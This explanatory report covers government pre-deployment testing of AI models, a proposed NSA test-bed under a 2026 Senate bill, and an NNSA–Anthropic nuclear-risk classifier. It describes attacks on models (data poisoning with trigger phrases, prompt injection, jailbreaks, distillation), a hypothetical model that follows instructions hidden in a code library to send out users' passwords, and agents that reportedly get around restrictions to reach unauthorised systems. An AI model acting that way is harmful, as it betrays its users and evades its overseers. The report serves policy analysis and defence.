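# Voluntary security guidance for AI developers based on government testing before release

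## Why governments test AI models before release, and what they can do with the results

Pre-deployment testing means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Developers routinely test their own models. Governments, chiefly those of the United States and the United Kingdom, now test some of them too, usually by agreement with the developer and sometimes in classified settings. By May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency, had completed more than 40 evaluations through its AI testing center, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

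Such tests reveal specific weaknesses or dangerous capabilities. Officials can report these findings privately to the developer, use them to write public advice, address them in a purchasing contract or, where a legislature has given them the power, order a fix. A 2026 US Senate bill would require the National Security Agency to turn test findings into voluntary guidance for developers.

### Threats to models and misuse of models

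Some findings concern attacks on a model. Others concern the harm that a person could do with a model in good working order.

Before a model is trained, attackers can poison its training data by planting text or images that make the finished model misbehave, perhaps only when it encounters a chosen phrase. Later, they can tamper with the model's files or the software around them. They can also steal the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and run the model on their own machines, where the developer's filters and account bans don't apply. Distillation copies a model's abilities without access to its weights. The copier sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers.

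Prompt injection and jailbreaks work through the text a model reads. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the model acts on them against its own user. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Safeguards here are any measures that stop a model from giving harmful help or being taken over, such as refusal training or a filter on its answers. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence act, has a similar list of threats, which includes tampering, prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction (a broader term that includes distillation) and supply chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts a component that the developer gets from a third party.

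On 8 September 2026, for example, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, across millions of interactions since at least late 2024. MeriTalk reported that the targets included variants of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. According to CyberScoop, the agencies described these campaigns as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

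That is one government's accusation against a rival's companies, and the damage from the copying is debatable. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Axios also cited a more conventional case of alleged theft, in which federal prosecutors in 2024 charged a former Google software engineer with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two firms in China.

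People can misuse a model without attacking it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), covers three forms of misuse by foreign actors: hacking campaigns, the design or development of weapons, and surveillance. A hacker might have a model search software for flaws and write the code that exploits them. A weapons programme might use one to work out why a procedure keeps failing, and a security service might use one to sort through more intercepted messages than its analysts could read.

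In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion that involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. KQED reported that OpenAI then said a combination of models had driven the intrusion, "including GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model". It was still unclear then whether the models had taken customer or partner data. The account mentions no criminal or foreign spy, so it documents the hacking capability that makes misuse possible, not a deliberate misuse. A government tester would want to know about that capability early, and one of the models involved had not yet been released to the public.

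Attacks on a model and misuse of it overlap. A jailbreak is both, and someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards and misuse the model. The distinction still matters because developers have different incentives to prevent each. A company whose weights are stolen loses its own property, so it has a commercial reason to act on a warning. If someone uses its model to break into a hospital's network, most of the loss falls on the hospital. Voluntary guidance will therefore probably work better against theft than against misuse.

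### The agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. In September 2023 it founded the Artificial Intelligence Security Center (AISC). According to the NSA, the AISC is part of its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center and was formed to detect and counter AI vulnerabilities.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It leads the US government's unclassified evaluations and focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its agreements also allow classified testing.

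The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research organisation that tests leading models before and after release and works on safeguards. It reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. In July 2026 the Prime Minister moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

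Both American centers have recently changed their names. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", but some still do not follow the order, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. AISC became the Super Intelligence Security Center, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Senate bill and CAISI's agreements with developers predate the order and have the older names.

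### What a government tester can add

A developer knows its own model better than any outside tester, but it often lacks knowledge of the threat. To judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous, a tester has to know whether the answer is correct and which step usually stops people who try to build the weapon. Governments classify much of that knowledge, so a developer's staff may be unable to write the test or grade the result. Similarly, an intelligence agency may know which hacking techniques a foreign service already has and which it is still looking for. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* makes its case on the basis of such knowledge, citing "deep technical expertise and extensive threat insights" and a "hacker mindset".

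Governments have a related advantage in their staff. The UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. CAISI draws on the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the US government who may join evaluations and regularly give feedback.

Governments can also see patterns across companies, while each company can examine only its own traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic had each accused Chinese firms of distillation months before the September advisory, but the agencies could describe a pattern across four developers' models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies also judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, a judgement no company is well placed to make.

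How much testers learn depends on which versions of a model the developer gives them. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. When a model refuses a request, testers learn little about what it could do once someone finds a jailbreak. Removing the safeguards lets them see its full ability, and testing the normal version as well shows how much of that ability the safeguards block.

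Most of these claims of advantage come from the agencies themselves, and an agency with the right mandate may still lack the means to carry it out. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, described CAISI as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. There are also doubts about its independence, which matters because a developer deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off will care who else hears the results. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. In November, the Associated Press reported in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

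### Why the timing matters

Before release, a developer can still retrain the model, add a filter, restrict access or delay the launch without disrupting customers who depend on the product. Findings are also safer to handle, since outsiders who learn of a weakness don't yet have a model to try it on. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), US officials said they extended CAISI's agreements to more developers in May 2026 to understand the security implications of powerful models before they reached the market. Executive Order 14409, also from 2026, concerns early government access to models with strong cyber capabilities.

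Problems found after release are still useful to know about if the model stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can quickly change the model, block a type of request or close an account. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy. The developer cannot change or recall those copies, restrict their use, or stop people from training the safeguards away. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, before CAISI published its assessment of the model. An assessment at that point can still warn users and help defenders prepare.

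The permanence of an open-weight release also has benefits. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion, and because it ran the model on its own machines, no attacker data or stolen credentials had to leave the company, according to a passage that readers quoted beneath Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Early testing matters for open-weight models because the developer gets only one chance to act on the results, but that is not an argument against releasing them.

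Some dangers become visible only after release. Laboratory tests could not have caught the distillation campaigns, because the evidence was millions of exchanges with models already on sale. Early testing can estimate how easily a model's abilities could be copied, but finding out who is copying them requires monitoring.

### From private advice to enforceable duties

Governments can attach very different amounts of legal force to what they learn. In rising order, the main forms are these.

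1. Private advice. Officials tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to do. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether it did anything. Secrecy can extend to the arrangements themselves: after the White House met leading AI companies in August 2026, the result was a voluntary framework that the government kept private, to the displeasure of smaller developers, as Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported.

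2. Published guidance. It still carries no penalty, but customers, journalists and insurers can read it and ask a company whether it complies. AISC and its partners issued guidance of this kind in May 2025 on securing the data that developers use to train and run AI systems, as NSA (2025) announced. NIST has a CAISSI draft open for comment until 22 February 2027 on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user. That sits a little awkwardly with the report that the center had stopped publishing, unless guidance and research count separately.

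3. A public promise. Here the company commits itself, and breaking its word costs it some reputation. In the United States a false public statement can also lead to a case under consumer protection law. The industry accord that the White House unveiled on 29 September 2026 may belong here. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

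4. A contract condition. A government buyer can make security a term of sale and withhold payment, or end the contract, if the developer falls short. The condition does not touch a developer that sells nothing to the government.

5. A disclosure law. The developer must publish its safety plans or report serious incidents, as California requires of the largest developers, and faces a penalty for silence or falsehood. A pure disclosure law leaves the quality of the security to the company, so long as it is truthful about it.

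6. An enforceable security duty. The law requires protection itself, and a regulator can investigate and fine a developer that fails to provide it. The European Union's AI Act imposes such duties on developers of the most capable models.

How much a government measure influences a developer depends on more than its legal force. A developer that earns a large share of its revenue from defence work may take a contract condition far more seriously than a statute with small fines. Private advice also puts some pressure on a developer when the agency giving it might later become a customer or a regulator.

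A statute can also impose a duty on a government agency without binding any company. Under the Senate bill, the NSA Director "shall share relevant guidance" to inform "voluntary vendor actions", where "vendor" means developer. A Director who shared nothing would be neglecting a legal duty, and Congress could demand an explanation or cut the agency's funds, but a developer could ignore the guidance without breaking any law. Section 1512 of the defence act works similarly. Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to write a security policy for the models the department uses, and a company acquires obligations from that policy only if the department puts them in a contract. A legislature could also do the reverse, binding companies to a security standard while leaving agencies free to withhold their findings. A developer might then comply in full and never hear of a weakness that a classified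 test had already exposed.

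## The Senate proposal for an NSA test-bed and voluntary guidance

Each year Congress considers an intelligence authorization act, which sets policy for the country's spy agencies and authorises their spending. In May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee sent its version for fiscal year 2027, S. 4615, to the full Senate. Section 704 would have the NSA's AI security center (AISC) run a test-bed, a controlled computing environment in which outsiders can test a model without being able to copy it. The NSA Director would also have to share security guidance that draws on tests of unreleased models in the test-bed. The section has fewer than 400 words, so much of its meaning depends on single phrases.

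### The test-bed

Section 704 would amend section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, which gave the AISC a statutory basis. Under that law, the center develops guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", which an earlier bill in the U.S. Congress defined as techniques for extracting information about an AI system or learning how to manipulate it. The center also promotes secure use of AI among defence contractors and the people who run national security systems, and performs any other function the Director considers appropriate. Section 704 would insert the test-bed just before that last item. The Director could arguably set up a test-bed under that item already, so the amendment mainly adds a set of terms and an instruction from Congress to create the test-bed.

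Researchers from companies and universities could use the test-bed at a subsidised price. Testing a large model takes a lot of expensive computing, and academics seldom get access to unreleased models. The section sets no other qualification, so a small security firm would be eligible, and apparently a rival developer's research team would be too. The Director must write terms of usage, which could exclude rivals or require security clearances but don't have to.

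Outsiders would test the model, which differs from the usual picture of a classified government test. The NSA's knowledge of foreign hacking or weapons programmes would inform the work only if its staff helped design the tests or studied the results. Section 704 lets the agency decide whether they do.

Researchers could test a proprietary model only "with the consent of the vendors". A developer could refuse for any reason, and could presumably attach conditions, such as providing only a version with the safeguards switched on. The center would not need consent to test models whose weights are already public, so it could open a test-bed without any company's cooperation, but it would then have no unreleased models to test.

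The test environment must stop testers and intruders from copying the model's weights, which may be the developer's most valuable property, and it must also contain the model. In October 2026, NSA (2026) and other agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions outside their users' intent, and said that such incidents can happen during testing. Their examples were agents that get around restrictions to reach unauthorised systems, move sensitive data out, or exploit vulnerabilities to gain access. Any of these would be especially serious in a test-bed run by an intelligence agency.

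Researchers who use the test-bed would mostly be free to publish. The Director may limit publication "only to the extent necessary to protect classified information or proprietary information" about the developers' models, so the Director could not hold back a paper merely because it would embarrass a company or the NSA. Researchers' freedom would depend on how the Director interprets "proprietary". A developer could argue that any weakness in an unreleased model is proprietary information, and if the Director agreed, the exception would cover most of what researchers find.

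Under a narrow reading, however, a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may be neither classified nor proprietary, and the Director would then have no ground for delaying its publication. Security researchers usually give a software maker time to fix a flaw before describing it publicly, but Section 704 does not provide for such a delay.

Other federal agencies could use the test-bed on a "cost-recovery basis", reimbursing the NSA for the cost of their use. A private security company would therefore get a discount that the Commerce Department would not. This makes some sense, since agencies have their own budgets and the NSA has no reason to pay for their programmes. But CAISI would have to find the money, and it might prefer to keep testing elsewhere.

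### The duty to share guidance

The "shall share" duty in paragraph (d)(3), "Voluntary security guidance", binds the Director but no developer. The guidance must be "informed by pre-deployment testing" in the test-bed. Developers don't have to submit models, reply to the guidance or explain why they ignored it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) states that the bill as a whole would have no substantial regulatory impact, which seems right for section 704.

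Even the Director's duty is loose, despite the word "shall". The Director decides what is relevant, and guidance "informed by" testing need not include the finding behind it, so a general recommendation to filter certain requests would probably be enough. The duty also depends on testing having taken place. If no developer lends an unreleased model, there are no results to draw on, and the Director would not break any rule by sharing nothing. Developers would therefore control the supply of findings as well as the response to them.

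The guidance is meant to help developers reduce both security threats to the models and the three foreign misuses that the bill names: hacking, weapons work and surveillance.

The list leaves out propaganda. This is odd because the Senate Intelligence Committee's report puts synthetic media for influence campaigns first among foreign abuses, and section 701 of the same bill, on sharing threat intelligence with companies, covers such campaigns. The list also leaves out domestic criminals and terrorists, perhaps because the NSA is a foreign intelligence agency. This second omission may matter little in practice. A developer often can't tell who a user is, so a filter that denies help to a foreign weapons programme will usually deny it to a domestic group too.

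A larger omission is models that do damage without anyone attacking or misusing them, like the agents in the NSA's October guidance. A researcher could easily find such behaviour in the test-bed. The Director could tell the developer, but would have no clear duty under (d)(3) to do so unless the behaviour also made the model easier to attack or more useful to a foreign actor.

### Guidance as a reward for taking part

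The paragraph has two stated purposes, to "incentivize participation by vendors of leading commercial models" and to promote national security. Guidance serves the first purpose by giving developers a reason to take part. A developer that lends an unreleased model risks a leak, a delay or an embarrassing paper, and it lets a spy agency learn where the model is weak. In return it gets outside testing and advice that may draw on intelligence it could not buy. Companies may value this, since the committee wrote in its report that it had "repeatedly heard" of a gap in the government's engagement with leading AI firms on counterintelligence risks, meaning risks from foreign spying. The committee did not name its sources.

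The two purposes conflict once the guidance exists. Guidance works best as a reward if developers that stay out don't receive it, but for national security, every developer whose model has the weakness should hear about it. Section 704 doesn't resolve this conflict because it doesn't specify who should receive the guidance. I expect the NSA would brief the developer of the tested model first and then decide case by case about the others, but the wording would also permit a purely public document.

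Some developers already cooperate without any such promise. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA had a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme, though the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. Those companies presumably have other motives, such as government contracts or the hope of avoiding regulation. Section 704 would also give them a statutory claim on the Director's attention, and it would outlast the administration that set up the programme. It would also bring in independent researchers with a right to publish much of what they find.

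### An imagined model's path through the scheme

Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to release a coding model in eight weeks, and the AISC asks to put it in the test-bed. Larkfield's lawyers worry about leaks, while its security team wants the extra testing. The company could refuse without penalty, but it agrees to lend two versions, one with its normal safeguards and one without.

The Director's terms of use let a university team and a small security firm send the model requests but not download its weights. After three weeks, the university team has shown that the model, while fixing an unrelated bug, follows instructions that the team hid in a code library and sends the user's passwords to an outside server. The security firm has found a jailbreak that gets the normal version to write a working attack on a type of controller used in water plants.

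NSA analysts look at both. The prompt injection is nothing unusual, but the jailbreak worries them because they know from intercepted messages that a foreign service has been trying, unsuccessfully, to attack the same controller. That information is classified, and nobody at Larkfield has a clearance. The company therefore receives a full description of the prompt injection and, separately, a recommendation to block requests about certain industrial controllers, without a reason. This response would probably satisfy the Director's duty.

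Larkfield fixes the prompt injection within a week because its customers would leave over stolen passwords. The filter is a harder decision. The filter would also block engineers who maintain those controllers, some of whom pay for the product, and Larkfield can't weigh their annoyance against the danger without knowing the secret reason. It could legally adopt the filter, adopt a weaker one, or release the model on schedule with no change. Unless Larkfield tells the NSA what it chose, the agency might find out only by trying the jailbreak on the released model.

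Meanwhile, the university team wants to publish a paper on the prompt injection. Larkfield objects that the paper would reveal proprietary information, and the Director has to decide. The decision may also affect a rival whose model has the same weakness and who doesn't know the decision is pending.

### What the text leaves open

Larkfield had eight weeks, but section 704 sets no deadline for opening the test-bed or for the NSA to turn results into guidance. The advice could arrive after the model was on sale or its weights were public. The drafters did set a deadline in section 701, which gives the NSA 180 days to start the pilot programme.

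The proposal also leaves open what form the guidance would take. A phone call would count, and so might a classified briefing or a public information sheet like the one from October. Some of these would be much more useful to a developer than others, because officials can share the exact prompt that defeated the safeguards in a private briefing but have to be vaguer in a public sheet. The committee's one-sentence explanation of section 704 covers the test-bed and pre-deployment testing but doesn't mention guidance.

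The committee's report also supports faster security clearances, or "one-time read-ins", for leading AI developers and researchers. A read-in lets someone hear a particular secret, so one employee with a read-in could have learned why Larkfield needed the filter. But the committee's accompanying order directs the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to produce a strategy for briefing companies, and it creates no right to a briefing on test-bed results.

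The Director decides whether rivals learn of a finding. Telling them would protect more users, but Larkfield might feel it had lent its model for its competitors' benefit. The Director has no duty to tell customers or the public anything, so their best source would be the researchers' papers. That makes the publication rule more important to them than the guidance paragraph. The NSA might also want to keep a weakness secret for its own spying. Section 704 doesn't address that conflict, though section 710 orders a review of how the government's process for such decisions handles AI.

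The section doesn't require anyone to follow up with a second test, a record of the developer's response or a report to Congress. The intelligence committees could still ask questions, but they wouldn't automatically receive even a count of the models tested or the recommendations adopted. Without those numbers, Congress would struggle to tell whether developers were acting on the guidance. An annual confidential count would fill much of this gap with little effort and keep the guidance voluntary.

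The guidance could also affect a developer's liability, because a written warning is evidence that the company knew of a danger. If Larkfield released its model without the filter and someone used it to attack a water plant, the plant's owners might try to use the NSA's guidance against Larkfield in court. Section 704 does not protect a developer from such a claim, even if the developer follows the guidance and still causes harm. This has a benefit, since fear of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to act on advice that is formally optional. But the same fear could lead its lawyers to advise against lending the model at all. It is hard to guess which effect would be stronger, and it would probably vary with how much a company wanted the NSA's goodwill.

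### Computing power from a revoked order

Paragraph (d)(2) requires the Director to make as much use as is practicable of resources, including infrastructure, that the government provides under section 5.2 of Executive Order 14110. President Biden signed that order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, sixteen months before the committee approved the bill.

Section 5.2, on promoting innovation, directed the National Science Foundation, among other things, to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computers, data and models for researchers. The foundation kept running the pilot after the order was revoked, so the clause can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, the Director has nothing to use, because nobody now provides anything "under" an order that has no force. A looser reading is that the clause identifies resources by their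 origin, and the Director should use whatever survives. The legal difference is small, because a Director who finds nothing practicable has complied on either reading.

The practical difference could be larger. Section 704 provides for subsidised access, but only its paragraph (d)(2) points to a source of equipment. The bill's spending figures for intelligence activities are in a classified schedule. The committee called a cost estimate impractical because the operations are classified, although it asked the Congressional Budget Office to estimate the unclassified provisions. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the bill and the committee report whether the test-bed has a budget.

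Even if the pilot's computers are available, they may be unsuitable, because developers would want strong assurances before putting unreleased weights on machines that academics share. Congress could fix the paragraph by naming the research resource directly, or delete it and let the NSA use its own equipment.

### Origins and current status

The outdated reference makes sense if the drafters reused older text. The likely source is the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (S. 4230), which U.S. Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced while Biden's order was still in force. It proposed an AI security center at the NSA with a research test-bed for companies and academics. The bill also covered voluntary tracking of AI incidents and would have had NIST start updating the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, to include weaknesses in AI systems.

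That bill did not pass. In December 2024, Congress wrote the AISC into law through section 6504 but left out the test-bed that supporters of section 704 are asking for.

Two drafting errors in the 2026 text also suggest that it reuses earlier language. The test-bed clause provides for "pre-deployment testing of to proprietary third-party models", as if someone had added testing to an older sentence about access to such models. The amended law would also skip from subsection (d) to subsection (f), so a subsection may have been dropped. Neither error changes what the section would do, but both are worth fixing before a court or an agency lawyer has to interpret it.

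The committee approved S. 4615 on 20 May 2026 by 14 votes to 3. All nine Republicans voted for it, as did Vice Chairman Warner and four others on the Democratic side. Senators Wyden, Heinrich and Ossoff voted against. The vote is weak evidence of support for the test-bed because it was on the entire bill. The two amendments the committee rejected in recorded votes, both Wyden's, concerned whistleblowers and the sale of location data by intelligence contractors.

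The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill. Vance (2026), in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, reported in July that the bill's priorities included AI, counterintelligence, oversight and open-source intelligence, which is intelligence from publicly available material. The focus on AI does not show that the committee supports a test-bed, because a bill could prioritize AI without giving outside researchers access to unreleased models. Even in the Senate bill, most of the eleven sections on AI deal with the intelligence agencies' own use of the technology.

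Congress passed the 2025 intelligence act as part of that year's defence bill, and it is taking the same route again. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text stamped 8 December 2026, includes an Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 as Division F. That heading does not show whether section 704 of S. 4615 survived, because negotiators may have dropped, rewritten or renumbered it since the Senate committee's May text. Readers can check whether Division F amends section 6504 of the 2025 act and whether the amendment includes the words "shall share relevant guidance". The defence package was still a bill on 8 December, so the NSA Director did not yet have any obligations to developers under it.

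## A nuclear safeguard built from classified expertise

The imagined company Larkfield received advice to filter certain requests, but not the secret reason for it. A real US agency and an AI developer have already worked around much the same difficulty. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, spent about a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure setting. It then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs. Although no law required it to, Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories. This one identifies conversations that may be about developing nuclear weapons.

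### Why neither could do it alone

Anthropic lacked the classified knowledge needed to tell which answers about nuclear weapons are dangerous. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), an update from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI companies, describes a similar problem in protecting nuclear sites, where developers without realistic information about threats struggle to design tests or decide what level of ability counts as a risk.

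NNSA had the nuclear knowledge but couldn't apply it to customers' conversations with Claude, because Anthropic had to keep those private and NNSA didn't control the filters. Few experts know both nuclear security and AI, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, and either community working alone risks misjudging the nuclear side or the AI.

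### Testing in a secure setting

The work began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet. NNSA staff red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to get harmful answers out of it, and the pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic has described itself as the first frontier lab to evaluate a model with NNSA in a Top Secret environment. The setting mattered because an expert's question can itself reveal a secret, so NNSA staff could not safely type their best questions into the public version of Claude.

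Six months in, a White House memorandum gave NNSA the lead in the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). Wendin Smith, then an NNSA associate administrator, told Axios that there was "a national security imperative" in testing whether AI could produce dangerous nuclear or radiological material.

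Both models were on the market during the pilot, so this was largely testing after release, unlike the pre-deployment testing in section 704. The timing did little harm because a developer can add a classifier at any time. But Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, sixteen months after testing began, whereas Larkfield had eight weeks. An agency could not build a safeguard like this from scratch in the usual gap between a finished model and its launch, but a developer can reuse an existing one with later models.

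Anthropic didn't disclose what the pilot found, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude ever gave NNSA's testers anything dangerous. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, doubts there was much to guard. She argues on the institute's website that a model is only as good as its training data, and that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

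Khlaaf is right that a model can't recite a document it wasn't trained on. But it might still help someone by explaining and combining public information, and Case Lackner and Kara accept that a group without state backing might manage to build a crude device from such information. The company also learns something about the user from a flagged conversation, even when the model's answer is useless. These are reasons to think a classifier could be worth having, but judging whether this one averts any real danger requires test results that remain secret.

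### Turning secrets into warning signs

After the year of red-teaming, NNSA drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic reported that NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to receive it.

The method works because a developer can use an indicator to look for a worrying sign without learning everything that makes it worrying. Anthropic's engineers were in roughly the position of a customs officer, who can work from a list of suspicious goods without knowing how each would fit into a weapon. They could apply NNSA's judgement to millions of conversations while most of the knowledge behind it stayed inside the government.

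The drawback is that Anthropic has to take the list partly on trust. If an indicator flags too many innocent people, engineers who don't know why it is there can't easily tell whether to loosen it. NNSA has to judge that for them, so it needs to stay involved after it hands over the list.

### Making the test conversations

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams built the classifier from the list. They tested it on invented conversations because Anthropic could not share real ones with a government agency without exposing its users, and NNSA could not share its classified material. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones from them, some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated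 the cycle.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the size of the set at more than 300 prompts. Anthropic reported these results:

- The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and missed 5.2%.
- It raised no false alarms on the benign prompts.
- It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

The two kinds of error are easy to confuse. The 5.2% were harmful conversations that the classifier let through, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first presented them as harmless ones that the classifier flagged. The story now carries a correction.

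The three figures also imply how many of the test prompts were harmful. If the only mistakes were missed harmful prompts, the 3.8% overall error rate equals the 5.2% miss rate multiplied by the harmful share of the set, so that share was about 73%. In a set of 300, that means roughly 220 harmful prompts and 80 benign ones, with 11 or 12 misses.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of benign conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in twenty, so the result doesn't rule out a true rate of around 3%. Anthropic wrote that the test suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, which is more than 80 prompts can support. The repeated adjustments are another reason for doubt, because a classifier tends to do better on prompts like those used to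 tune it than on new ones.

### A small false-alarm rate when harmful requests are rare

Suppose that people hold a million conversations with Claude on nuclear subjects, and that ten of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. (Both numbers are invented.) With a detection rate of 94.8%, the classifier catches nine or ten of the attempts. The share of flagged conversations that are truly harmful is

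real share = (d × h) / (d × h + f × b)

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate, h the number of harmful conversations and b the number of benign ones. Here h is 10 and b is 999,990.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real attempts among flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1 in 106 |
| 3.7% | 37,000 | about 1 in 3,900 |

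If ten in every million conversations are real attempts, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand will produce about a thousand false alarms per million conversations, and more than 99% of the people it flags will have done nothing wrong. Raising the detection rate from 94.8% to 100% would catch, on average, half an extra attempt per million conversations and would leave the false alarms unchanged. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a classifier that never flagged anybody would be right 99.999% of the time.

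The 300-prompt test could not have exposed this problem because nearly three-quarters of its prompts were harmful. To be reasonably confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 varied benign conversations without a false alarm. For a rate below one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. If it blocks the answer, a thousand students and engineers go without one. If it only sends the conversation for closer review, most of them never notice, though some would object to the review.

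### The classifier in use

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other monitoring. Anthropic reported that it soon produced false alarms, flagging people who were only discussing the news when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the headlines. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations and reviews them together, correctly identified these as harmless.

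A second stage of this kind can help when a classifier's false alarms far outnumber the real cases it catches. If the second stage cleared 99 of every 100 false alarms and kept every real case, the thousand false alarms in the middle row of the table would shrink to ten, and about half of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes the two tools make different mistakes. The second stage would not help if a disguised request fooled both.

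The evidence that the classifier catches bad actors is weaker. In Anthropic's example of a success, the classifier flagged prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a fair blind test, and better evidence than the artificial set. But the red-teamers meant their prompts to look concerning, whereas a spy would try to look like a student. Anthropic gave no count of flags, false alarms or real attempts in live traffic, which are the numbers needed to fill in the table.

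### Other developers

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum as a "blueprint" for safeguards that others could build with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. However, Anthropic's wording describes an approach rather than a finished product, and it suggests that each company would need its own arrangement with NNSA. The agency might not want its list widely copied, since the list shows which subjects worry it.

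There is little public sign that anyone took up the offer. The Frontier Model Forum update from January 2026, five months after the announcement, mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's work, but it names no developer that had adopted the tool. It also describes uncertainty about which safeguards companies should build. The omission is weak evidence against adoption, because the forum releases material from its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* only after experts have reviewed it for hazards. A company could be running a similar classifier without disclosing it.

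OpenAI tested its o1 model for nuclear risk by having nine specialists with industry and government experience question a version that it had not trained to refuse. Such experts can find problems without a government partner, though they can't pass on any secrets they know. Through separate work with NNSA, OpenAI's models run on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, one of the agency's laboratories (NNSA, 2025). But the laboratory is a user of the models there, so we can't infer from this whether OpenAI uses the classifier.

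In early 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, O'Brien and Toropin reported for the Associated Press. The dispute was over military use, because Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Although the dispute did not concern the partnership's nuclear safeguard, an NNSA spokesperson said in March that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026).

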